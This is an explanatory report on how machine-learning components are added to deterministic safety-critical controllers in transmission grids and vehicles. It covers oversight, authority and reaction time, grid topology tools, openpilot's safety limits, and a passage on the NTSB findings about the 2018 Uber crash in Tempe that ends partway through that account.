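# Adding machine learning to deterministic safety-critical controllers in power transmission and automated vehicles: oversight and risk

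## What deterministic controllers do and where machine learning is added

A deterministic controller is a device or program that follows rules or equations engineers can read and check, and gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. These controllers disconnect short-circuited power lines, keep grid frequency steady and keep a skidding car on course. Grid companies and vehicle makers are now adding learned components to these systems, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

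Power transmission and automated vehicles work under the same kind of safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US academies of science, engineering and medicine, lists power-grid control in the same table as anti-lock brakes, stability control and collision avoidance. A malfunction in any of these systems can injure people or do wider damage. When something goes wrong, a car can usually slow down and stop, but a grid has no safe stopped state, because hospitals, pumps and homes draw power at every moment and would lose it in a shutdown.

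### The grid, from milliseconds to hours

The fastest controllers on a transmission grid are protective relays. A relay sits at the end of a line, measures current and voltage there, and trips a circuit breaker when the measurements fit the pattern of a short circuit. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*, a trade-press account of one vendor's unusually fast relays, describes a fault in New Mexico that lasted about 24 milliseconds. The relays at the two ends of the line operated in 1.56 and 2.21 milliseconds, and nearly all the rest of the time was needed for the breakers to open. If a fault persists, generators fall out of step with one another. The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation defines a "critical fault clearing time", the longest fault through which the system stays stable. No person takes part in a decision this fast, but engineers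 choose the relay's settings beforehand.

Frequency control works over seconds and minutes. All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America. When a large power station drops out, the remaining generators slow slightly and give up some of the energy stored in their rotation. Each generator's governor then senses the falling speed and feeds more energy to the turbine. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, compares this to a car's cruise control. The governor responds in proportion to the frequency error. At the typical setting, an error of 5%, or 3 hertz, would call up the generator's full capability, so a fall of 0.1 hertz calls up about a thirtieth of it. If the frequency keeps falling, separate relays disconnect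 preselected blocks of customers.

Governors stop the fall without bringing the frequency back to 60 hertz. That is the job of automatic generation control, a program in the control centre that collects measurements every two to six seconds and sends raise or lower signals to power stations. It steers by a single number, the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter error

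Interchange is the net flow of power across the area's borders, with imports counted as negative. B, also negative, is the help the area must give its neighbours, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 megawatts and is taking in 310, the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz, and B is −50. The interchange term is −10 and the frequency term adds 5, so the ACE is −5 megawatts. The area should therefore generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is above target. An engineer with the same readings can work through this odd-looking result on paper and see where it comes from.

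Over minutes to hours, people in control rooms make the larger decisions about which power stations run, which lines come out of service for repair, and how much reserve to hold. Their main constraint is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 1,000 megawatts each and are carrying 600 each. Both are well within their limits, but if one fails, the other must carry 1,200, so the grid already violates the rule while both lines are working.

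They can solve it in advance by lowering the flow, or they can keep a remedial action ready, such as a switching operation or a change of generation that would relieve the remaining line in time. The European Union's guideline allows both. It classes the grid as being in a "normal state" when the available remedial actions would be enough to handle every failure on a prescribed list, and in an "alert state" when all flows are within limits but those actions would not be enough for at least one of the failures. Control-room software simulates the listed failures one after another. The transmission system operator (TSO), the company that runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region, is responsible for the result.

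### The control units of a vehicle

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units, small computers that each read a few sensors, run fixed software many times a second and drive a motor, pump or valve. The brake control unit turns a requested deceleration into hydraulic pressure at each wheel, and the steering unit turns a requested angle into motor torque. The units execute these requests in much the same way whether they come from the driver or from a driving computer.

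Stability control uses the same brakes to keep the car turning in the direction the driver steers. It compares the steering direction with the rate at which the car is actually turning, and when the two diverge it brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or a camera to estimate the time to collision with an obstacle ahead, which in the simplest case is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away would hit it in two seconds. Hard braking on a dry road stops the car in about 14 metres, so braking has to begin within roughly one second.

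An automated vehicle adds layers above these units. In the typical architecture that the National Academies describe, a perception stage identifies objects, a planning stage chooses a path, and a control stage converts the path into steering and braking commands, which the control units carry out. Perception depends heavily on machine learning, and the example in the report has eight separate computer-vision components for different sensors and detection tasks. Designers can build the control stage, though, with conventional methods, machine learning or a mixture.

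### Repeatable behaviour and correct behaviour

A deterministic controller responds the same way whenever the circumstances are the same. The response can still be wrong, but because it is repeatable, engineers can reproduce a failure, trace it to a rule or a number, and confirm that a repair works.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) requires power companies to set certain relays so that they detect every fault without limiting how much power the lines can carry or hampering the operators. These aims conflict, because a relay that is set too sensitively will disconnect a healthy line every time heavy load crosses its threshold, which is when the grid most needs the line.

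A controller can also have no faults and still meet a situation its designers did not foresee. Emergency braking that assumes a dry road will start too late on ice, even if every part works. The National Academies explain that one standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers faults, and another, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended in circumstances beyond their capability.

Once its training has ended, a neural network, like a conventional controller, will usually give the same output for the same input, but engineers lose the ability to inspect the rule it follows. A conventional component has a written specification. According to the National Academies, a learned component has a set of training examples instead. Those examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. The network can also learn things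 from them that nobody intended. The committee cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A reviewer would remove such a rule from a written specification, but in a trained network it stays hidden until a test happens to expose it.

### Five places to insert a learned component

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes grid uses of AI, some in service and some still in research, that fall at five points in the control chain. Each has a counterpart in vehicles.

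1. The component supplies an input. A model forecasts demand and conventional software plans generation from the forecast; in a car, a vision network turns camera images into a list of objects for the planner.
2. It tunes a setting. Software adjusts the thresholds of protective relays as the layout of the grid changes; a learned estimate of tyre grip could similarly shift the point at which stability control cuts in.
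3. It proposes an action to a person. A control-room assistant recommends a switching operation that the operator carries out or declines; a dashboard display suggests a lane change to the driver.
4. It acts within limits that another layer enforces. A neural network proposes a new operating point for the grid and a physics-based check tests it first; a learned planner drives the car while a runtime guard, a simpler and separately verified layer, can block its commands.
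5. It replaces the controller. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, for the job of automatic generation control; in a vehicle, a single network can produce the steering and braking commands directly.

A learned component is advisory if it proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it, and closed-loop if its output reaches the equipment without a person approving each action. Recommendations to an operator are clearly advisory and replacement controllers are clearly closed-loop, but components that only supply an input are harder to classify. A demand forecast is advisory if a dispatcher reads it and then makes a plan. If software uses the same forecast to commit power stations, the model is part of the control loop, even if its vendor calls it advisory. The object list in an emergency braking system is also part of the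 control loop, because the system will not brake for a pedestrian missing from the list.

A system is not advisory just because a person is watching it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes systems that cannot proceed without human approval from systems that act on their own but can be interrupted by a supervisor. Only the approval step stops a wrong action before it happens.

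Companies can move a component gradually from advising operators to controlling equipment. Stewart and colleagues recommend first running it in parallel with human decisions, then letting it make recommendations for approval, and finally letting it control specific functions without approval once it has met a clear criterion, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. That rate would be respectable for an adviser but is far too low for a fast controller. A program that recalculates every six seconds produces 14,400 outputs a day, of which 144 would be wrong at a 1% error rate. The criterion therefore has to become stricter as the number of unreviewed actions grows.

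### Why authority and reaction time matter more than the model

Authority is the range of effects a component's output can have on the equipment before another layer limits it. Reaction time is the interval between a wrong output and the harm, during which a person or device could still intervene. Together they largely determine how much harm an error can cause. The same type of neural network might forecast tomorrow's demand, where a dispatcher has hours to notice an absurd figure, or trip breakers, where a wrong output can cut power before anyone notices.

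The risk ratings in the white paper by Stewart and colleagues follow this pattern. They assessed what the same attacks and failures, including falsified inputs and tampered models, would do in different grid applications. Among the examples they compared, predictive maintenance was rated lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. These ratings are expert judgements with no incident counts behind them, and they warn that a use rated moderate at one utility could rate high at another. Their reason fits the same pattern, since they say much depends on how the AI is integrated and relied on.

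Reaction time also limits which remedies are available. Stewart and colleagues advise that a human should supervise an AI controlling a transmission breaker. That is workable for planned switching, but in fault protection a person cannot approve each trip, because the relay finishes its work in two milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this and allow full automation where people are physically too slow, if the system's design and safeguards assure its safety. The faster the function, the more of the oversight has to happen in advance, when settings and limits are chosen. Drivers have nearly the same problem. In the emergency-braking example above, a driver who takes a second to react has used up all the available time.

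The type of model still affects risk, which depends on how often harm occurs as well as how severe it is. A model's design affects how often it errs and whether anyone can tell. Engineers can read a small decision tree. Models with the equations of power flow built into them are less likely to predict physically impossible states. The National Academies caution that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers that nonetheless become unstable. A better model makes errors less frequent, but the worst errors remain as damaging as before unless someone also restricts what the component is allowed to do.

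### Why the old controller usually stays

The most obvious reason to keep a deterministic controller is that it has already been shown to be safe. The National Academies describe a process that runs from hazard analysis through design, testing and validation to certification, with every later change recorded. A company that replaces the controller with a learned one has to make the safety case again with weaker evidence. The National Academies committee finds that today's machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards expected of safety-critical systems, since the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. Adding a learned component upstream leaves the approved controller unchanged, but it avoids only part of the work of making a new safety case, because the original case assumed inputs of a certain quality and a learned input may not meet that assumption.

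Much transmission equipment serves for decades, and a transmission system operator cannot take its grid out of service to refit it, so new software has to work with relays and generators of different ages. Stewart and colleagues urge integrators to make new systems work with existing technology before replacing it, partly so that staff accept the change. They also recommend keeping traditional control as a backup, at least at first, so that operations can revert to it when the learned component fails or goes offline.

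Meanwhile, the old controllers are getting harder to run unaided. The white paper cites data centres, whose demand depends on computing activity rather than the weather and time of day, which load forecasters have always relied on. It also argues that the number of choices on a modern grid is outgrowing what people can process. It rates the consequences of not using AI as high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous grid control, the application with the most dangerous failures. On those judgements, an operator gains more, at less risk, from a learned component that informs the existing controllers than from one that replaces them.

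## How transmission operators add machine learning to grid control

Much of the new decision software in transmission control rooms deals with congestion, which arises when a line would carry more than its limit, either immediately or if another part of the grid failed. The usual remedy is redispatch, in which the operator pays a power station on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and one on the other side to produce more. Congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026). Operators can often relieve the same lines at almost no cost by changing the grid's topology, which is how its lines connect at substations.

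Power between two places spreads over all the paths that join them, and more of it takes the path with the lower impedance, the opposition to alternating current. Suppose the loss of one line would leave 900 megawatts flowing over two paths that can carry 500 each, and the first path has half the impedance of the second. The first would carry 600 megawatts, which would overload it, and the second 300. An operator may be able to prevent this by opening a busbar coupler, a substation switch that joins two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines connect to. Power on the first path may then have to take a longer route. If that doubles the path's impedance, each path carries 450 megawatts, which removes the overload without changing any power station's output.

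### From forecast to switching order

TenneT, the Dutch TSO, built GridOptions to find such changes. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have altered the usual flows. Operators start in the evening by checking whether the grid will be secure the next day.

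Planning begins with a forecast of the power that each point on the grid will feed in or draw over the day. Learned forecasting models like those Stewart and colleagues describe would be used at this step. GridOptions takes the forecast as given, so an error in the expected solar output carries through to every later step. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and list rechecking the plans against real-time data as future work.

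Conventional software then runs the usual failure simulations on the forecast to find any overloads. TenneT's operators were used to software that stopped at this point, and they had to work out a remedy themselves.

GridOptions then calculates the flows for every permitted topology at every time step. A topology is permitted if it has no more than three open couplers, leaves at least two lines or transformers on each busbar, and keeps the whole grid connected after any single failure. For speed, the software uses DC power flow, a simplified set of linear equations that assumes uniform voltages and no losses. It discards most of the results and keeps topologies that stay within limits for many hours in a row, since operators prefer to switch rarely.

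The remaining topologies form a kind of road map. Each point on the map is one topology at one time, and each step to the next time has a cost that reflects the switching it needs and the line loading it leads to. A shortest-path algorithm, of the type used in route planners, finds the cheapest way through the day. The cost combines five aims:

- low loading with everything in service
- low loading after the worst single failure
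- few times in the day at which anyone has to switch
- few open couplers
- little switching at each change.

A short list of plans then goes through a full AC power-flow calculation, which includes the voltages that the DC version leaves out. TenneT runs this calculation in the commercial simulator it uses for its other operational studies. The results appear on a dashboard that shows the highest loading for each time step, with values above warning thresholds in yellow or red. Operators can open any plan to see the flows after each failure. The substation drawings use the same graphics as the energy management system, the control room's main software. The dashboard is also meant to mark switches that cannot be operated remotely. An operator who accepts a plan carries it out through the existing control system, not through GridOptions.

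### Why operators see several plans

The five aims conflict. The plan with the lowest loading may need switching all day, while the simplest plan may leave a line slightly over its limit. A single set of weights would fix the trade-off in advance, so the software draws many sets at random and finds the best plans for each. It then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, leaving about 20 to 30 plans for a day.

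In one example from Viebahn and colleagues, the operators' preferred arrangement, with all couplers closed, would have broken the N-1 rule for many hours. An alternative that changed two substations in the morning removed every overload except in one time step. An operator might still reject this plan for a reason missing from the data, such as a repair crew at one of the substations, and would then have other plans to choose from. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that showing evidence for and against several options makes people less likely to accept or dismiss a recommendation without examining it.

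However, an operator has to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it, and two dozen new plans every evening would be too many. The full search was also too slow. For the first deployment, TenneT therefore moved the search offline, where it runs on historical days, and gave operators a fixed shortlist. Each evening the software applies the new forecast to the listed plans, runs the AC calculation and displays the results. Staff revise the list less often, for example once a month, after reviewing new candidates with the operators.

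### What GridOptions has achieved

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. A proportional cut of that size would bring a line heading for 115% of its limit down to between 92 and 104%, which might remove the overload or leave some of it for redispatch. They do not state how many days the range is based on, and they leave a detailed analysis to a separate article. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) quotes the same range from the original paper and adds no new evidence for it.

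GridOptions also contains no machine learning. It calculates flows from physical equations and finds plans through a search, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as one possible way to speed it up. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, including Viebahn, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO's control room, which is accurate only if AI includes optimisation without training. The best-documented "AI" advisory tool in a transmission control room is therefore a deterministic calculation with some random sampling.

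TenneT staff later published work on the tool's two main limits, its small area and its slow search. In one line of work they improve the search, and in another they train neural networks to replace it.

### Why the search is hard

The number of possible topologies multiplies with every substation that operators are allowed to change. Elia, a grid company with operations in Belgium and Germany, has built a search tool called ToOp for much larger areas than GridOptions covers. Westerbeck and colleagues tested it on planning data from two European TSOs, using one congested moment from each. To measure overload, they calculated how many megawatts each line would carry above its limit after the worst failure for that line, then added up the results for all lines.

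| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers | 1,526 | 872 |
| Failures simulated | 752 | 365 |
| Substations that can be reconfigured | 67 | 50 |
| Possible substation actions | 168,596 | 19,070 |
| Lines and transformers that can be disconnected | 318 | 145 |
| Overload before switching (MW) | 1,269 | 2,637 |
| Lowest overload found (MW) | 160 | 905 |

The first grid has about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> combinations of three substation actions and two disconnections. ToOp evaluated 768,064 of them in three minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, evaluating them all would take about 300 million years.

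ToOp instead uses a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes promising topologies, combines parts of different ones, and keeps the better results. It stores the best topologies separately for different amounts of switching, so a plan that needs little switching is compared only with similar plans. It does not train a model on past data, and each run starts from the unchanged grid.

Operators in Germany have about 45 minutes to settle on a topology before redispatch planning starts, and those in Belgium aim to finish in under 30. Westerbeck and colleagues therefore set a 15-minute target for the software, to leave operators time to review its proposals. Operators need this time because ToOp does not test short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, the ability of generators to stay in step after a disturbance. Of the 15 minutes, loading the grid data takes seven, start-up and display two,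 and the AC checks five.

Only 16.9% of the candidates from the fast search for the second grid passed the AC check. Many of the others failed because the AC calculation could not find a solution, which may indicate voltage collapse but can also result from data errors. In about a quarter of cases, the DC equations had predicted an improvement, but the AC results showed a worse overload or more overloaded lines than before. Without the AC check, operators would have received some of these harmful plans.

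The results also show why operators who rely on experience alone may miss good plans. On the first grid, no single change helped. Relief required two substation splits, or one split with two disconnections, so an operator who tried the steps one at a time would have rejected each of them. On the second grid, a plan with four changes left 905 megawatts of overload and a plan with two left 918. The difference is barely larger than a normal forecast error, so Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators would choose the simpler plan.

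Planning for a whole day greatly increases the number of options. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studied one badly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. Each hour had between 19,590 and 39,180 possible topologies, so choosing freely in all 24 hours would give about 10<sup>106</sup> different plans.

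Because operators do not want to switch every hour, the paper's method divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours with the same topology. A day with at most five changes can be divided in only 44,552 ways, and for each block the software can look up the topology with the lowest worst-case loading. This finds every best trade-off within set limits on switching and open couplers. The search took less than three minutes, after a much longer calculation of the flows for each topology.

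With all couplers closed, the worst loading after a failure would have reached 144% of the limit that day. The best plan brought it down to about 80% with five changes. Groeneveld and colleagues also gave an evolutionary algorithm, related to the one in ToOp, 30 minutes on the same problem. It found no plan that kept the loading below 100%, although the exact method had found some that needed only one change. This shows that an approximate search can return a reasonable-looking set of plans that lacks the ones an operator would most want, and that nobody would notice without an exact answer to compare it with. The same difficulty applies to a neural network that proposes plans. The comparison does not show that ToOp itself misses good plans, because it covers one day, relies on DC equations and uses a different algorithm.

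Even an exact search depends on a complete list of constraints, and many constraints have never been written down. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, drew up a list by showing operators proposed topologies and asking whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. *InnOpTEM* (Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a German research project that tried four approaches to topology optimisation and found that operators would still have to run extensive checks on the results, covering busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power that shifts into lower-voltage grids.

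### Agents trained in a simulator

A trained neural network can propose an action almost instantly because the lengthy calculation took place during training. That would make it useful in real time, when even 15 minutes is too long to wait. Most research of this kind uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator associated with RTE, the French transmission system operator, and with the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions.

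In Grid2Op, an agent receives the state of a simulated grid, including generation, demand and line loading. It chooses an action, such as moving a line from one busbar to another, and the simulator calculates the new flows and advances five minutes. The run ends early if the grid can no longer carry enough power to its customers. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, guided by rewards.

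Agents trained in this way often learn to do nothing. De Jong and colleagues explain that the normal topology is satisfactory most of the time and better ones are rare, so random experiments seldom find one. They avoided the problem with imitation learning, training neural networks on 196,477 decisions made by a slower program. That program simulated the possible actions and picked the one that left the lowest maximum loading, in some cases after allowing for the loss of any line.

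De Jong and colleagues also identified a flaw in the usual way of describing a grid to a neural network. Many researchers use a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between connected pieces of equipment. In the standard version, two lines in a substation are linked only if they share a busbar, even though a single switching action could join lines on different busbars. The network therefore has little information about what its actions would connect. The team added links for these potential connections, and the revised network performed best on the kinds of grid it had trained on. Both graph networks also performed better than an ordinary neural network when different lines were out of service, which matters because maintenance changes a real grid all the time.

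These tests used a standard model with 14 substations and 20 lines. The larger grid in the ToOp study has 67 substations that operators can reconfigure and more than 1,500 lines and transformers. Success on the small model is evidence that the representation works, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would find good actions on a national grid.

Current methods struggled on a more demanding benchmark that Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) worked on with transmission system operators in *MARL2Grid-TR*. In this benchmark, several agents each control part of a grid. They must plan over long periods with incomplete information and respect hard physical limits.

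This research could reach control rooms through projects such as AINETUS, a collection of open-source software to which RTE and TenneT contribute. Its reinforcement-learning agents recommend switching and redispatch, and other components explain the advice and estimate how uncertain it is. One function is meant to predict when an agent is about to fail, which would give the operator time to take over. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the project, lists it at the "sandbox" stage on its page *AINETUS* and gives voltage control as a future use.

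In *AINETUS*, a presentation to the foundation's technical council, Bessa reported that the components had been tested within the research project. The plan was to integrate them on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with further releases until March 2027. That work would show whether the components run together, but they would still need a trial on live data in a control room. Another question to settle before that trial is how often the advice passes a full power-flow check on a real grid. Neither the benchmark nor the project's published plans give a figure for this.

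### Language-model assistants

Language models help control-room staff find and summarise information. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, presented an assistant called GridCompanion in April 2026. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), the software runs on the grid company's own computers with models such as Mistral Small 4, so no operational data leave the building. It gathers information from existing applications and helps staff analyse faults, write documentation and evaluate power-flow results.

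GridCompanion has read-only access to those applications, so a mistaken answer cannot open a breaker directly, but it can still mislead the operator. If an assistant leaves an alarm out of a fault summary, the operator may take the wrong action even though the control system is working correctly. The first trials in operational grid environments are under way, and the magazine's account includes no measurements of the answers' accuracy.

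### How much is in service

The widest survey of the field is *Network Topology Optimisation*, published in late 2025 by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid in Great Britain. It draws on interviews with six software vendors and nine transmission system operators (TSOs), and on published material. It counts topology tools as partly developed and operational at 13 TSOs, most of which are a long way from automated control. Current tools are used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and typically a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. Commercial products have been in live use for less than three years.

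A handful of transmission operators are at an early stage of using machine learning, but most tools rely on conventional optimisation. NESO lists speed among the advantages of learned methods, but their drawbacks include sensitivity to changes in the network and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. It found no tool of any kind that handles line loading, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale.

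None of the tools in the survey was fully integrated with the energy management system or with SCADA, the system that collects measurements from substations and sends commands back to them. Vendors often have to build a separate copy of the network model. If that copy is out of date, for example because a line has since been taken out of service, a plan can pass every check and still be wrong for the current grid.

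One entry in the survey suggests more automation. NESO describes the best interface it saw as having "automated execution for 95%" of topology actions, selected from robust options by operator-defined rules. It is unclear whether the software operates switches or only runs the calculations unaided. The latter is more likely given the lack of integration with SCADA, and nothing in the entry indicates a learned component.

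GridOptions, ToOp, AINETUS and GridCompanion are all advisory. GridOptions has been deployed in a control room, planning staff at two TSOs are evaluating ToOp, GridCompanion is in early trials, and AINETUS is in development. GridOptions and ToOp have had the most success in searching for topologies, and they do this without machine learning. AINETUS and GridCompanion use learned models, but there are no published results from live operation for either.

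Going further could save money, but the savings are easy to overstate. A vendor's tool in North America saved $100 million in congestion costs, according to NESO. For Great Britain, the survey estimates that combining two or three switching actions could save a further 1 to 3% of balancing costs, or £75 million a year. Balancing costs were £2,506 million in 2023/24, so £75 million is the top of that range and the bottom is about £25 million. University studies have estimated reductions in congestion costs of up to 50%, but they relied on long calculations and more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

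NESO has set a cautious timetable, with a first tool by March 2028 and a complete one in 2036. The first tool would use DC power flow and be run with the help of a support team. NESO plans to keep machine learning in a separate research branch, where engineers can test it without making the production tool depend on it.

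## How machine learning is added to vehicle control

Most learned components in vehicles, unlike the advisory tools in transmission control rooms, are closed-loop because nobody has time to approve each braking command. Their designers rely on other software or a driver's intervention to limit the damage from a wrong output.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and is 60 metres from the point where a pedestrian will enter its lane. She is 6 metres from the lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so both will reach that point in four seconds. A braking command passes through seven steps.

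| Step | What happens in this example | How engineers usually build it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras record images; radar and lidar measure distance with reflected radio waves and laser light | Conventional electronics |
| Detection and classification | Software finds an object and labels it a pedestrian | Learned |
| Tracking | Software links successive detections and calculates her speed and direction | Mostly conventional |
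| Prediction | Software estimates that she will be in the lane in four seconds | Learned, rule-based or both |
| Planning | Software chooses to slow down | Rule-based, learned or both |
| Control | Software turns the plan into a requested deceleration | Mostly conventional |
| Braking | The brake control unit sets the pressure at each wheel and keeps the wheels from locking | Conventional, developed to safety standards |

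If the car brakes immediately, it can stop within 60 metres at a gentle deceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared (m/s²). If the software takes two seconds to detect the danger, only 30 metres remain and the car needs 3.75 m/s². If braking starts with 15 metres left, the car needs 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. The command may therefore reach the brake unit too late even if the unit works perfectly.

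Tracking matters as much as recognition here. When the software first detects the pedestrian, it has no earlier positions from which to calculate her speed. If it treats her as stationary, she is an object 6 metres outside the lane, and braking appears unnecessary.

### Learned perception with a rule-based planner

In the most conservative arrangement, neural networks produce a list of objects and a conventional software planner decides how to respond to it. Engineers can read the list, so if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can find out whether the pedestrian was missing from the list or the planner responded wrongly to a correct entry. They can also test the planner alone by giving it thousands of invented lists.

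This arrangement is weakest at the interface between the perception software and the planner. The planner's rules need definite labels and speeds, but the perception software's outputs are often uncertain and may change several times a second. Engineers therefore have to write more rules for handling uncertain or changing labels, and a mistake in those rules can be as dangerous as a missed detection. The Uber crash described below involved mistakes of this kind.

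### An end-to-end driver with a parallel stack

An end-to-end driver is a neural network, or several networks trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. It can learn responses that nobody has written down as rules, such as edging forward at a crowded junction, but engineers lose the readable object list, which is the easiest place to check the system's work.

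NVIDIA supplies driving software called DRIVE AV for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company says an end-to-end stack does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside it for redundancy and guardrails. In a separate post on the car's safety rating, NVIDIA states that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. The rating comes from Euro NCAP, which tests how well cars help prevent crashes and protect people in them, and it does not establish how well one stack catches the other's mistakes.

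In principle, a classical stack can check a proposed path without knowing why the neural network chose it. If the path would take the car within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian, conventional software can calculate the distance and reject the path, but only if the classical stack has detected the pedestrian. The classical stack may also use machine learning, since recognising people in camera images generally requires a trained network. If both stacks use the same perception network, they can both miss the same person.

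Designers must also decide which stack's output to use when the outputs conflict. If the classical stack always overrides the learned stack, the vehicle may brake for harmless objects, but if it seldom does, it provides little protection. The distance rules and switching logic that resolve these conflicts are part of the design of the runtime guard.

Even a well-designed check covers only the hazards its designers chose to include. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated faulty commands that made a vehicle skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Monitors that checked only local driving safety detected none of these faults.

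### openpilot and its interface board

Drivers can also add a learned system to a car they already own. The open-source software openpilot, from comma.ai, provides adaptive cruise control and lane centring in supported production cars. It is a Level 2 system on the six-level scale published by the engineering association SAE, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road at all times.

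The computer that runs openpilot's neural network can send commands to the car's control units only through panda, an interface board with its own small processor and safety code written in C. When the board powers up, it sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode for that car model.

comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that the board then keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets the variable and cancelling cruise control clears it. Pressing the brake pedal must always clear it immediately, whatever the neural network is requesting. While the variable is clear, the board blocks control commands.

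The board also limits the commands it lets through. It allows at most 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. For steering, comma.ai follows two international standards for driver assistance. It calculates in the software's *Safety* documentation that a command at the steering limit would take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. The driver is supposed to correct a wrong command in that time.

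These limits leave an inattentive driver little time to react. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so a wrong steering command at full strength would take it over the line in less than 0.9 seconds. In the pedestrian example, openpilot could stop the car from 60 metres away but not from 30, because that would take 3.75 m/s², which is above its braking limit. The driver or the car's own emergency braking would have to supply the extra braking.

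comma.ai claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. The claim holds for the commands that the board can check. A modest steering command towards an oncoming lorry is within every limit, and the board has no camera with which to recognise the danger. comma.ai's argument therefore also relies on the driver, and on the idea that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". In a bend, that gives the driver very little time. A car that stops steering at 90 km/h in a bend with a radius of 300 metres will be a metre off its path in about one second.

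The separation makes the learned part easier to change. comma.ai invites users to modify the neural network, the controls and the sensors, as long as they do not change the board's code or the driver monitoring. Developers who change the safety code must keep and pass the full set of safety tests and give up the openpilot trademark. comma.ai bans developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers, but it cannot stop anyone from compiling open-source code and installing it in a car.

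### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and had no crosswalk at that point. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system that used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise.

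In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed what the driving system had recorded. The timeline begins well before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the Volvo's path |
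| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, with a collision imminent |

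The car's sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away. Braking at less than 2 m/s² from that moment would have stopped the car before it reached her. However, the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her label, so it repeatedly lost the record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

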